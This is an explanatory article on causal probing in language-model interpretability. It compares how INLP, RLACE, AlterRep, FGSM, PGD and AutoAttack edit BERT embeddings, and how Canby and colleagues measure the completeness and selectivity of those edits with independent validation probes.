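# Completeness and selectivity as measures of how reliable causal probing interventions are

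## Causal probing and the two ways an intervention can fail

Causal probing tests which properties of a text a language model uses to produce its output. A researcher picks a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, edits the model's internal representation of it, continues running the model from the edited state, and checks whether the output changes. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

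If an edit leaves part of the target property in place or disturbs other properties, a change in the model's output, or the lack of one, does not reliably show whether the model uses the target property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024; final version December 2025) defines a measure for each of these failures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it disturbs other properties.

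### Embeddings, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new embedding for every token from the previous layer's output, mixing in information from other tokens. Much of the early causal probing work used BERT, a Google model whose standard version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each embedding. BERT was trained largely to fill in blanks. The symbol [MASK] replaces a hidden word, and the model uses the last-layer embedding at that position to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

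None of those 768 numbers is marked with what it represents, so researchers use probes. A probe is a classifier, usually small, that predicts a property of the input from an embedding. To build a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher collects many sentences already labeled as one or the other, runs them through the model, records an embedding from each at a chosen layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the embedding. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

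The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe:

p(singular) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the embedding, θ contains the learned weights (one for each number in h), b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A linear probe divides the space of embeddings with a flat boundary, with singulars on one side and plurals on the other. Probes that are small neural networks can have curved boundaries.

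### Present in the embedding, or used by the model

If a probe does much better than guessing on sentences it was not trained on, the embedding carries information about the property, but the model may not rely on that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to how researchers build probes. They train the model first, freeze it, and then train the probe on a different task, so what the probe learns need not reflect how the model uses the embedding.

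*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can extract the property from it but the model does not use it. Extractability is necessary for use, because a model cannot use a property that its embeddings do not contain, but it is not sufficient.

Spurious encodings are easy to produce deliberately. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only training sentences with a singular subject. Subject number was useless for the task because it never varied. Probes still recovered it from the encoders' representations with 76% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as probes on encoders trained with both singular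 and plural subjects. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. In a separate comparison, probe accuracy fell to between 67% and 70% when the word vectors started out random. These were small models of an older design, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the family that includes BERT, to later work.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes on BERT for six linguistic properties, then removed each property from the last-layer embeddings and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes could tell whether a word began or ended a phrase with 85% and 83% accuracy respectively, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively. Removing coarse part-of-speech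 information (noun, verb and so on), on which probes reached 92%, cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Elazar and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal, though six properties is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

The same gap appears in more recent work. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits embeddings into separate features and compares the features a probe uses with those the model uses. Deleting features that both used flipped the model's output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used.

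### Causal probing step by step

The standard test case for causal probing is subject-verb agreement, the rule that English verbs match their subjects in number. In the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the subject is "boy", so the correct verb form is "opens". The plural noun "keys" is a distractor. It comes right before the blank, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "open". Such distractors do mislead some models. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts experiments from 2016 in which an older type of network made more agreement errors when a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. In the tests by Canby and colleagues, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.62% of the time, although most of their sentences contained no such distractor.

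BERT must therefore get the subject's number from somewhere. The following experiment tests whether it gets the number from the encoding that a probe has found.

1. The researcher trains a probe to predict the subject's number from the embedding at [MASK]. It may seem odd to look for the number of "boy" at the position of a different word, but the layers carry it there. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT passes number information from noun to verb between its third and eighth layers, mostly by way of other tokens in the sentence.
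2. The researcher runs the sentence through the model up to the chosen layer, takes out the embedding at [MASK], and uses the probe to compute an edited version that should encode a plural subject. Methods differ in how they compute the edit: some project the embedding, some reflect it across the probe's boundary, and some follow the probe's gradient.
3. The edited embedding goes back into the model in place of the original, and the remaining layers run as usual. The sentence still has "boy" in it, and the model's weights are the same as before. Only the embedding at [MASK] is different.
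4. The researcher compares the probabilities of "opens" and "open" with those from the unedited run.

If "opens" was more probable than "open" before the edit but less probable after it, that is evidence that the model uses the edited encoding to select its verb. If the two probabilities hardly change, that is evidence that the model does not use that encoding. In practice, researchers repeat the procedure on many sentences and report how much the model's accuracy falls.

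The edit in this example is a counterfactual intervention, meant to make the embedding encode a different value of the property, here plural instead of singular. The alternative is a removal intervention, meant to make the embedding encode no value of the property. Elazar and colleagues used removal in the experiment on phrase boundaries, and their term "amnesic" refers to it.

After a perfect counterfactual edit, a model that uses subject number should switch to "open" with some confidence. After a perfect removal, the subject should no longer favour either form. The model may well still choose "opens" in this particular sentence, perhaps because of a general bias towards singular verbs, so a removal experiment has to rely on the average over many sentences. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes how such an experiment works: establish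 that the model contains the information, remove it, check whether word prediction gets worse, and use controls to rule out the possibility that any edit of the same size would have done as much harm.

### How a bad edit spoils the inference

Suppose the edit moves the embedding at [MASK] towards plural but not far enough, or changes one trace of the subject's number and misses another. If the model still prefers "opens", a researcher who assumes the edit was complete will conclude that BERT does not use this encoding of subject number. That conclusion does not follow, because the model may have used the information that the edit left behind.

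This problem affects published results. The removal method of Elazar and colleagues deletes only information that a linear classifier can find, as they stress. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words left visible, probes on later layers could still recover most of it, losing only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, take this as a sign that the edits were incomplete. The finding on phrase boundaries is open to the same doubt. BERT may not use phrase boundaries when it predicts a word from its last layer, or it may use a form of the information that a linear edit does not remove.

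An edit at a single position can also be undone by later layers. If a researcher edits the embedding at [MASK] in an early layer, the embedding of "boy" is still intact, and later layers can copy the subject's number back to [MASK]. Canby and colleagues avoid this in their test of BERT's behaviour by editing the last layer, after which only the word-prediction step remains.

An edit can instead change too much. The embedding at [MASK] can also encode the grammatical number of "keys", and the model may not store the two numbers separately. If subjects and neighbouring nouns tend to agree in number in the training sentences, the probe can learn to predict one number partly from the other, and an edit computed from that probe will then alter both.

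Suppose this happens, and "open" overtakes "opens". The model may be using the subject's number, or it may give some weight to the nearest noun, and the edit may have strengthened the plural signal from "keys" enough to change the output. In the second case, the change came from damage to "keys" and is no evidence about "boy". Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised this objection to removal methods in 2022, arguing that damage to correlated properties could account for most of the methods' effect. Even without any correlation, an edit large enough to wreck the embedding will lower the model's accuracy whatever property it was meant for, which is why Elazar and colleagues ran controls.

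Incompleteness mostly undermines findings that a model does not use a property, while unselectivity mostly undermines findings that it does. If the output changes after an incomplete but otherwise clean edit, the model does use the property, and only the estimated size of the effect is too low. If the output does not change after an unselective edit, the null result is usually still valid, but not always. For example, an edit that pushed "boy" towards plural and "keys" towards singular could have effects that cancel out, leaving the output unchanged. A researcher who does not know in advance which result will come up needs to guard against both failures.

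An intervention should therefore be both complete and selective. It is complete if the embedding afterwards encodes only the intended value of the target property or, in the case of removal, no value at all. It is selective if the embedding encodes every other property as before. Elazar and colleagues proposed this as an ideal but doubted that it was always attainable, since a model may not encode properties separately. If the number of "boy" and the number of "keys" share directions in the embedding, no edit can change one without changing the other. Satisfying only one requirement is trivial, since an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective.

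### The other meaning of "selectivity"

Selectivity also has an older meaning in probing research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might score well by memorising words, whatever the embedding contained. To check this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one each time the word occurs, and trained a second probe to predict those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real property and accuracy on the random labels. For parts of speech, a small neural network reached 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

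Both senses of "selectivity" are in current use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses Hewitt and Liang's definition, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a version of their measure for probes of two modern open models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) scores edits to Llama 3 for completeness and selectivity as Canby and colleagues define them. Canby and colleagues state in a footnote that they follow Elazar and colleagues, not Hewitt and Liang.

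The older measure evaluates a probe and the newer one evaluates an edit, so a good score on the first does not guarantee a good score on the second. A linear probe that memorises random labels poorly can still use the number of "keys" when predicting the number of "boy", and an edit computed from it will damage both. Elazar and colleagues also explain why random labels make a poor control for removal experiments. A probe predicts random labels by telling words apart, so removing the information it uses makes the model worse at telling words apart. This harms word prediction whether or not the model uses parts of speech.

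## How nullspace, reflection and gradient interventions change an embedding

Every edit starts from an embedding and at least one interventional probe, which the researcher uses to compute the edit. Canby and colleagues compare six methods. INLP and RLACE are removal interventions, which remove the embedding's components along the directions that reveal whether the subject is singular or plural. The other four are counterfactual interventions. AlterRep reflects the embedding across the probe's boundary, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack search for an edit that changes the output of a nonlinear probe. Each method has an adjustable setting for the strength of the edit.

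A made-up embedding with two numbers instead of 768 can show the geometry. Let h = (2, 1), and let a linear probe have weights w = (0.8, 0.6) and no constant term. The probe's score is the dot product w · h = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The probe predicts singular if the score is positive and plural if it is negative, so the boundary is where the score is 0. Because w has length 1, the score of 2.2 is also the distance from h to the boundary.

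### Nullspace removal with INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, and tested it mainly on removing gender information from word vectors. The nullspace of a linear probe is the set of all points whose dot product with w is 0. With two numbers it is a line, and with 768 numbers it is a flat space of 767 dimensions. INLP moves each embedding to the nearest point in that space:

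h′ = h − (w · h) w

In the example, h′ = (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32), which scores 0. An embedding of a plural subject lands on the same line and also scores 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the two.

A different probe may still be able to. The point (0.24, −0.32) is 0.4 times (0.6, −0.8), the direction that runs along the boundary, and the projection did not touch that 0.4. If singular and plural subjects also tend to differ along this second direction, a new classifier can learn to separate them. INLP therefore works in rounds:

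1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the embeddings.
2. Project all the embeddings onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and project again.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common value.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because the earlier rounds have left nothing along those directions for a classifier to use. The rounds therefore combine into a single edit that applies to any embedding, including those of sentences that INLP never saw in training:

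h′ = h − (w₁ · h) w₁ − (w₂ · h) w₂ − … − (wᵣ · h) wᵣ

The strength setting is the rank r, the number of directions that the edit removes. For a property with two values, each round adds one direction. Canby and colleagues try every rank from 0, which changes nothing, to 40. In the two-number example, rank 2 would reduce the embedding to (0, 0), and rank 768 would reduce a BERT embedding to all zeros.

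Elazar and colleagues used INLP in their removal experiments, which is why those experiments are limited to linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe vectors, an older type of embedding in which each word has one fixed vector. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

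### RLACE and the choice of directions

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the property, but removing a different direction may impair prediction more. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. If the rows of a matrix X are the embeddings and y lists the values of the property, the best predictor points along (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which INLP removes first. Removing the direction Xᵀy instead, which measures how each number in the embedding varies with the property, leaves linear regression unable to predict the property from the embeddings. The two directions generally differ, so INLP may have to remove more dimensions than necessary to achieve the same result.

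Their alternative, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, also written R-LACE), searches directly for the most damaging directions. It sets up a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that may remove at most r directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of ℓ(yₙ, σ(θ · P xₙ))

Here xₙ is the nth embedding, yₙ is its label, ℓ is the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse), and σ turns a score into a probability. Training alternates between adjusting the predictor's parameters θ a little to lower the loss and adjusting the projection P a little to raise it. If training converges, even a predictor that has adapted to the projection cannot recover the property.

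Projections of a given rank are hard to search over because they do not form a convex set, meaning that the average of two of them is usually not a projection. RLACE is called "relaxed" because it searches a larger, convex set that includes such averages. After every step, it pulls P back into this set. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the final matrix is close to a proper projection.

Once RLACE has found its directions, it edits an embedding exactly as INLP does. With a single direction w = (0.8, 0.6), it would also turn (2, 1) into (0.24, −0.32). It differs from INLP in which directions it finds and how many it needs. In a test on short biographies, a linear classifier predicted a person's gender from BERT's embedding with 99.32% accuracy. Removing one direction with INLP lowered this only to 98.98%, while removing one with RLACE lowered it to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% that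 comes from always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had first compressed the embeddings to 300 dimensions, and INLP had to remove about 100 directions to match RLACE's result. Removing that many also cut the accuracy of predicting the person's profession from 79.14% to 71.94%, while removing one direction with RLACE cut it only to 78.86%.

The two methods can therefore remove very different amounts of information at the same rank. At rank 1, RLACE may have removed everything a linear classifier can find, while INLP still has most of its iterations left. But RLACE, like INLP, misses nonlinear information. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender from the GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy after the RLACE edit.

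Researchers have since questioned whether INLP's many rounds are useful. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 paper on the same gender data, replaces 35 rounds of INLP with one well-chosen projection and gets similar protection against linear classifiers. After the first eight rounds, random projections worked about as well as INLP's own, which suggests that the later rounds were not detecting subtler traces of gender.

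Papers also disagree about which projection changes embeddings least. Ravfogel and colleagues argued in 2020 that orthogonal projection does the least harm, because it moves each embedding to the nearest point in the nullspace. *LEACE* (2023) points out that this holds only if the space where the embeddings must land is fixed in advance. Linear erasure determines which directions must be removed but not where the embeddings end up, so an oblique projection can change them less on average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that also targets nonlinear information. Its rank again trades removing the property against preserving everything else. Canby and colleagues test neither of these later methods, so their removal results cover only INLP and RLACE.

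### Reflection with AlterRep

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduces AlterRep, a counterfactual method built on INLP. AlterRep takes an embedding, the directions w₁ to wₘ that INLP found, and a target value. INLP would delete the embedding's component along each direction, but AlterRep puts each component back with the sign that the target value requires.

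Write h_N for what remains of h after INLP's projection. If plural is on the negative side of every boundary, the edit towards plural is

h′ = h_N − α ( |w₁ · h| w₁ + … + |wₘ · h| wₘ )

and the edit towards singular has a plus sign in place of the minus. The 2021 paper writes the formula with powers of −1 instead of absolute values, but the result is the same. All the directions must have length 1.

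The example has one direction, and h_N is (0.24, −0.32). With α = 1, the edit gives (0.24, −0.32) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.52, −1.64), which is the mirror image of the original point. The new score is −2.2, so the probe now predicts plural as strongly as it predicted singular before.

The strength setting α scales the embedding's distance from the boundary after the edit. At α = 4, the example moves to (−6.8, −5.6), with a score of −8.8. An embedding already on the plural side of a boundary keeps its distance from that boundary at α = 1 and moves further away at higher values. At α = 0, only h_N remains, which is INLP's edit, so a very weak AlterRep edit is close to a removal rather than to no edit.

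After the edit, every INLP classifier predicts the target value for any positive α, however small. For any one direction, say w₁, the part h_N contributes nothing to the edited embedding's score because it lies in the nullspace, and neither do the other directions, because they are at right angles to w₁. The only term left is −α |w₁ · h|, which is negative unless the original embedding was exactly on the boundary.

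The proof of this guarantee assumes boundaries that pass through the origin. If a classifier has a constant term b, the edited score is b − α |w₁ · h|, which can stay positive when α is small. The guarantee also covers only the classifiers that INLP trained, and a probe with a different boundary may disagree with all of them.

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep on sentences like "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", where the verb belongs to "skater" and "the officers love" is a relative clause. They edited the embedding at [MASK] to wrongly encode that the verb was inside the relative clause. If BERT uses that information as English grammar requires, it should tend to match the verb to "officers". With eight directions and α = 4, the probability of the wrong verb form rose by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise in layer 7. The effect appeared only in the middle layers,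 although linear probes could find the clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the initial word embeddings. Edits along eight random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

They also tried different values of α. Most gave similar results, but at α = 8, and to a lesser extent at α = 6, errors also rose in control sentences where the edit should have had no effect. They suggest that a large α can push embeddings too far from anything the model normally produces.

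For implementing AlterRep, the 2021 paper is a better source for the formula than the appendix of Canby and colleagues, which almost certainly contains a misprint. Each term of the sum in the appendix ends in the embedding h instead of the direction w. Contrary to their text, the printed formula would add or subtract multiples of the whole embedding, including the parts that the method should leave alone. With several directions, it could even move an embedding from the correct side of a boundary to the wrong one.

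### Gradient methods: FGSM

INLP, RLACE and AlterRep all depend on straight directions and flat boundaries. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) wanted a method that would work with any probe whose output changes smoothly with the embedding, including neural networks with curved boundaries. They borrowed one from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Kos, Fischer and Song had already altered the internal code of an image model in this way, and the decoded image resembled the class they had aimed for.

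The case for nonlinear probes depends partly on the layer. Davies and Khakzar note that a network must make information linearly separable by its final layer for a classifier there to use it, but need not do so in earlier layers. But flexible probes are more prone to memorising, which worried Hewitt and Liang. For their gradient methods, Canby and colleagues use neural network probes with one to three hidden layers and choose the probe that is most accurate on held-out sentences.

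The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. As an intervention it takes an embedding, a probe and a target value. The researcher computes the probe's loss on the target value, which is large when the probe gives that value a low probability. The gradient of this loss shows, for each number in the embedding, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step in the opposite direction:

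h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ L(h, target))

Each number in the embedding goes up or down by exactly ε, the strength setting, unless the gradient for that number is zero.

For simplicity, suppose the probe is still linear and the target is plural. Both weights are positive, so raising either number in h would make singular more probable and increase the loss on plural. FGSM therefore lowers both by ε, giving (2 − ε, 1 − ε). The score falls by 0.8ε + 0.6ε = 1.4ε and reaches the boundary when 1.4ε = 2.2, at ε ≈ 1.57. With ε = 1, the edited embedding is (1, 0) and its score is 0.8, so the probe still predicts singular. The prediction changes to plural with ε = 2, which gives (0, −1) and a score of −0.6.

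In a real embedding, a much smaller ε is enough because hundreds of small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the score of a linear classifier changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a direction of length 1 spread its weight evenly over 768 numbers, that sum would be about 27.7, and an ε of about 0.08 would lower the score by 2.2. Canby and colleagues test 29 values of ε from 0.005, which has very little effect, to 5, which could overwhelm the original embedding.

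AlterRep moves an embedding only along the directions INLP has found, whereas FGSM changes numbers with tiny weights as much as those with large ones. For a linear probe, this lowers the loss as much as possible when no number may change by more than ε, but it is not the shortest route to the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the same point about images, noting that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works.

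#### The sign in the formula

In their appendix, Canby and colleagues write the FGSM formula with a plus sign where the one above has a minus, and they compute the loss on a label y. Their main text describes the attacks as minimising the loss on the target value. The two are consistent if y is the original value, here singular. Adding the gradient then raises the loss on singular, which makes singular less probable and plural more probable. For a property with two values, the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, so both versions give the same edited embedding.

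If y stood for the target value, a plus sign would move the embedding away from the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives both conventions, using a plus sign with the original label and a minus sign with the target. Davies and colleagues mix the two, putting a plus sign with the target label although they also describe the step as minimising the loss. This looks like a notation error, but copying the formula literally would reverse the intended edit. With three or more values, the choice of label also matters, because moving away from one value does not determine which other value the embedding moves towards.

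### PGD and AutoAttack

With a linear probe, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a single step is enough. With a curved boundary, the signs can change along the way, so the direction of a large FGSM step may be right only at the start. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues made it a standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

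After each step, if any number in the embedding has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD sets it back to that limit. This keeps the embedding inside a box that extends ε in each direction from the original. The "projected" in the name refers to this correction, not to nullspace projection. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as much more effective than FGSM at fooling image classifiers, especially those trained to resist attacks.

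Canby and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps, a number they take from Davies and colleagues, who used it with a step size of ε/10. The α in the PGD formula is the step size and is unrelated to the α of AlterRep. In the two-number example, 40 such steps would reach the same point as one FGSM step because the probe is linear.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines several attacks under the same limit ε. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. A third, called Square, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. Canby and colleagues allow it up to 5,000 queries to the probe. AutoAttack is less likely than FGSM to miss an edit that would change the probe's prediction, but it needs far more computation.

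All three methods limit the size of the edit but not what else it alters. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer the theoretical bounds on side effects that INLP has. In their experiments on BERT and the related model RoBERTa, they chose ε = 0.1 by trial and error. Smaller values changed too few of the models' predictions, and at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage.

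### What a stronger setting does

The table shows the example after each edit at different strengths. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the original and edited embeddings.

| Edit of h = (2, 1) | Edited embedding | Score | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP or RLACE, rank 1 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0 | 2.2 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (−1.52, −1.64) | −2.2 | 4.4 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (−6.8, −5.6) | −8.8 | 11 |
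| FGSM or PGD, ε = 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 2 | (0, −1) | −0.6 | 2.8 |

Rank, α and ε are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. Rank takes only whole values, and each increase of 1 removes one more direction completely. Both α and ε are continuous, but α sets a change relative to the embedding, while ε sets an absolute change. At α = 1, AlterRep moves an embedding with a score of 0.1 by 0.2, and one with a score of 5 by 10. FGSM changes the numbers in both embeddings by the same ε.

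Across a set of sentences, AlterRep therefore moves every embedding to the target side of its own classifiers' boundaries at any positive α, and a higher α moves it further. FGSM at a low ε flips only the embeddings that were already close to the boundary. With the linear probe from the example, an ε of 1 would flip only the singular embeddings with scores below 1.4. A higher ε would flip more of them.

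In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues said AlterRep had an advantage over an earlier gradient method by Tucker, Qian and Levy because a single number with a clear geometric meaning controls the size of the edit. Davies and colleagues claim a similar advantage for their own method, because researchers can raise ε in steps as small as they like.

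## Validation probes as the measuring instrument

The scores in the table above come from the same probe that supplied the edits, so they show only that each formula produced the probe scores it was designed to produce. If a researcher measured completeness with this probe, any sufficiently strong edit would score well, regardless of its effect on the model's own encoding of the subject's number.

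Nobody can directly read what an embedding encodes, so Canby and colleagues measure it with the output of a separate validation probe, which plays no part in computing the edit. The probe should give singular a probability of 1 if the embedding encodes singular with certainty, and should give singular and plural 0.5 each if the embedding encodes no information about number.

In the two-number example, suppose a validation probe trained on other sentences has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first number in the embedding. The table shows the probability that each probe assigns to singular.

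| Edit of h = (2, 1) | Edited embedding | Interventional probe | Validation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| INLP, rank 1 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (−1.52, −1.64) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | (0, −1) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two probes output nearly the same probabilities for the original embedding but different ones for the edited embeddings. After FGSM, the interventional probe gives plural the higher probability, while the validation probe gives singular and plural roughly equal probability. After INLP, the interventional probe gives the two roughly equal probability, but the validation probe still gives singular a slightly higher one.

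A validation probe has to output the value that the model encodes, even when that value is wrong for the sentence. If an intervention successfully changes the encoded number of "boy" from singular to plural, the probe should output plural. But the probe is trained on the true number of each subject, so it learns the model's encoding only to the extent that the model encodes the number correctly. It is fairly safe to assume that BERT does, because it rarely prefers the wrong verb form.

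### Data, candidates and accuracy

The sentences come from a corpus of more than a million that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg took from Wikipedia in 2016. Canby and colleagues keep only those whose verb has both forms in the model's vocabulary. They use 40% of the sentences to train validation probes, 40% to train interventional probes and 20% to test the edits. Because the training sets don't overlap, the two probes can't agree merely because they memorised the same examples.

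In this corpus, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of the distractor. In the test set of the February 2025 preprint, which covered only BERT, about 50,000 of the 305,000 sentences have a distractor like "keys" directly before the blank. Roughly 14% of these distractors are plural after a singular subject, compared with 29% after a plural subject. A validation probe trained on all of the data could therefore respond to an edit that changed either word's number.

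To prevent this, Canby and colleagues take a random subset of the validation data in which the two numbers are statistically independent. They make it as large as possible while preserving the overall share of singulars for each noun. They leave the correlation in the interventional probes' data because researchers can't always remove it in practice. The subsampling removes only the correlation between these two properties, so if a subject's number is correlated with something else, such as the topic of the sentence, a validation probe may still rely on that.

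For each layer and each property, they train several candidate probes. The linear probes differ in learning rate. The neural networks have one to three hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units and are trained at one of three learning rates, which makes 36 combinations. The candidate that is most accurate on held-out sentences becomes the validation probe. In the preprint, this was always a neural network.

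On BERT's last layer, the preprint reports an accuracy of 99.4% for the subject's number and 88.4% for the distractor's. In the earlier layers, accuracy was at least 89.7% and 87.3% respectively. The corresponding figures in the published text are 97.3% and 94.4%. The text does not name the model for these figures, but the plots in the same section are for Pythia-160M, a small model that predicts each word from the words before it.

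The distractor probe's 88.4% accuracy is only about 7 points better than always answering "singular" would achieve, because 81.5% of the distractors in the preprint's test set are singular. For the subject, always answering "singular" would score 69.8%, almost 30 points below the validation probe. Selectivity depends on the distractor probe, and a probe that makes this many mistakes on ordinary embeddings can measure small changes in edited ones only roughly. It could miss real damage to the number of "keys", or respond to changes that have nothing to do with "keys".

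*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* uses the same design for Llama 3 and Pythia-70M, except that its distractor probe has a third possible output, for sentences without a distractor. Its selectivity scores therefore also depend on whether an edit makes a distractor seem to appear or vanish. This means they are not strictly comparable with the scores for BERT. On some tasks, the interventional probes for Pythia-70M reached only about 70% accuracy, which made AlterRep, FGSM and PGD unstable, so the researchers gave those probes more training data. A validation probe can show that such an edit failed, but not that a poorly trained interventional probe caused the failure.

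### Gradient edits as attacks on a probe

Gradient edits are adversarial attacks on a probe. In image recognition, such attacks often work on other classifiers trained for the same task, even ones with a different design and different training images. A gradient edit might likewise change the output of both the probe it targets and the validation probe, and so score high on completeness, without changing the information that the language model uses.

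The form of the calculation does not rule this out. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations of a classifier's decision are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. They argue that the two differ in what the change means, and that judging this inside a network requires interpreting its hidden layers. This distinction is little help here, because causal probing is itself an attempt to interpret hidden layers.

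An FGSM edit can also lower a validation probe's score when that probe has little in common with the one used to make the edit. For example, consider a linear validation probe whose weight vector has length 1, spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and an edit with ε = 0.112, the setting at which all three gradient methods were most reliable on BERT's last layer in the preprint. If only 60% of the embedding's values move in the direction that lowers this probe's score and 40% move the other way, the score still falls by about 0.6. At ε = 5, the strongest setting tested, it would fall by about 28.

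Two probes that both capture the model's real encoding of number will have similar weights, and a genuine edit to that encoding should change the predictions of both. The probes would therefore agree whether or not something is wrong.

Experiments on small arithmetic models give some support to this worry. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. Using probes, they found a² and −b² in its embeddings, and several other methods, including a test of how the model learned a related task, indicated that the model used these variables. But gradient-based edits to the variables never made the model produce the answer matching the edited values.

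In a second experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a model on two arithmetic tasks that shared one intermediate variable. Nonlinear probes, unlike linear ones, also recovered a variable that was irrelevant to the task. Gradient edits computed from the nonlinear probes again gave no evidence that the model used any of the variables, including those it needed. They concluded that the edits acted more as adversarial examples for the probe than as meaningful changes to the model's input. This conclusion concerns the probe that produced the edits. An independent validation probe might have exposed the problem or failed in the same way.

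Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) anticipated the comparison with adversarial attacks in *What if This Modified That?*, which introduced gradient edits based on syntactic probes. They tested the edits on ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the boy and the girl [MASK] tall", where both "was" and "were" are possible, depending on whether the speaker saw two people or saw one and commented on the other. Each edit was meant to produce one of the valid readings, whereas an adversarial attack on an image is meant to produce a wrong answer. They added that an edit which changes the probe's output but not the model's is also informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different things.

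This defence only partly covers agreement sentences. "The boy with the keys" is unambiguously singular, so an edit towards plural targets the wrong value for the sentence. The second half of the defence also requires checking the model's output, which neither completeness nor selectivity takes into account.

Canby and colleagues safeguard the measurement in two ways. They use separate training data, and they repeat the experiments with linear validation probes for BERT and, in the published version, for Pythia-160M. The repetition is useful because the main validation probes and the interventional probes for the gradient methods come from the same range of neural networks, so they may share weaknesses that a linear probe lacks.

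On BERT, the gradient methods scored about the same with linear and neural network validation probes, and the order of the methods within each layer didn't change. Among the linear methods, using linear probes lowered AlterRep's selectivity, which reduced its lead in the later layers, and made INLP and RLACE more complete and less selective. Canby and colleagues expected this because a neural network probe, unlike a linear one, can use nonlinear information that a linear edit leaves intact.

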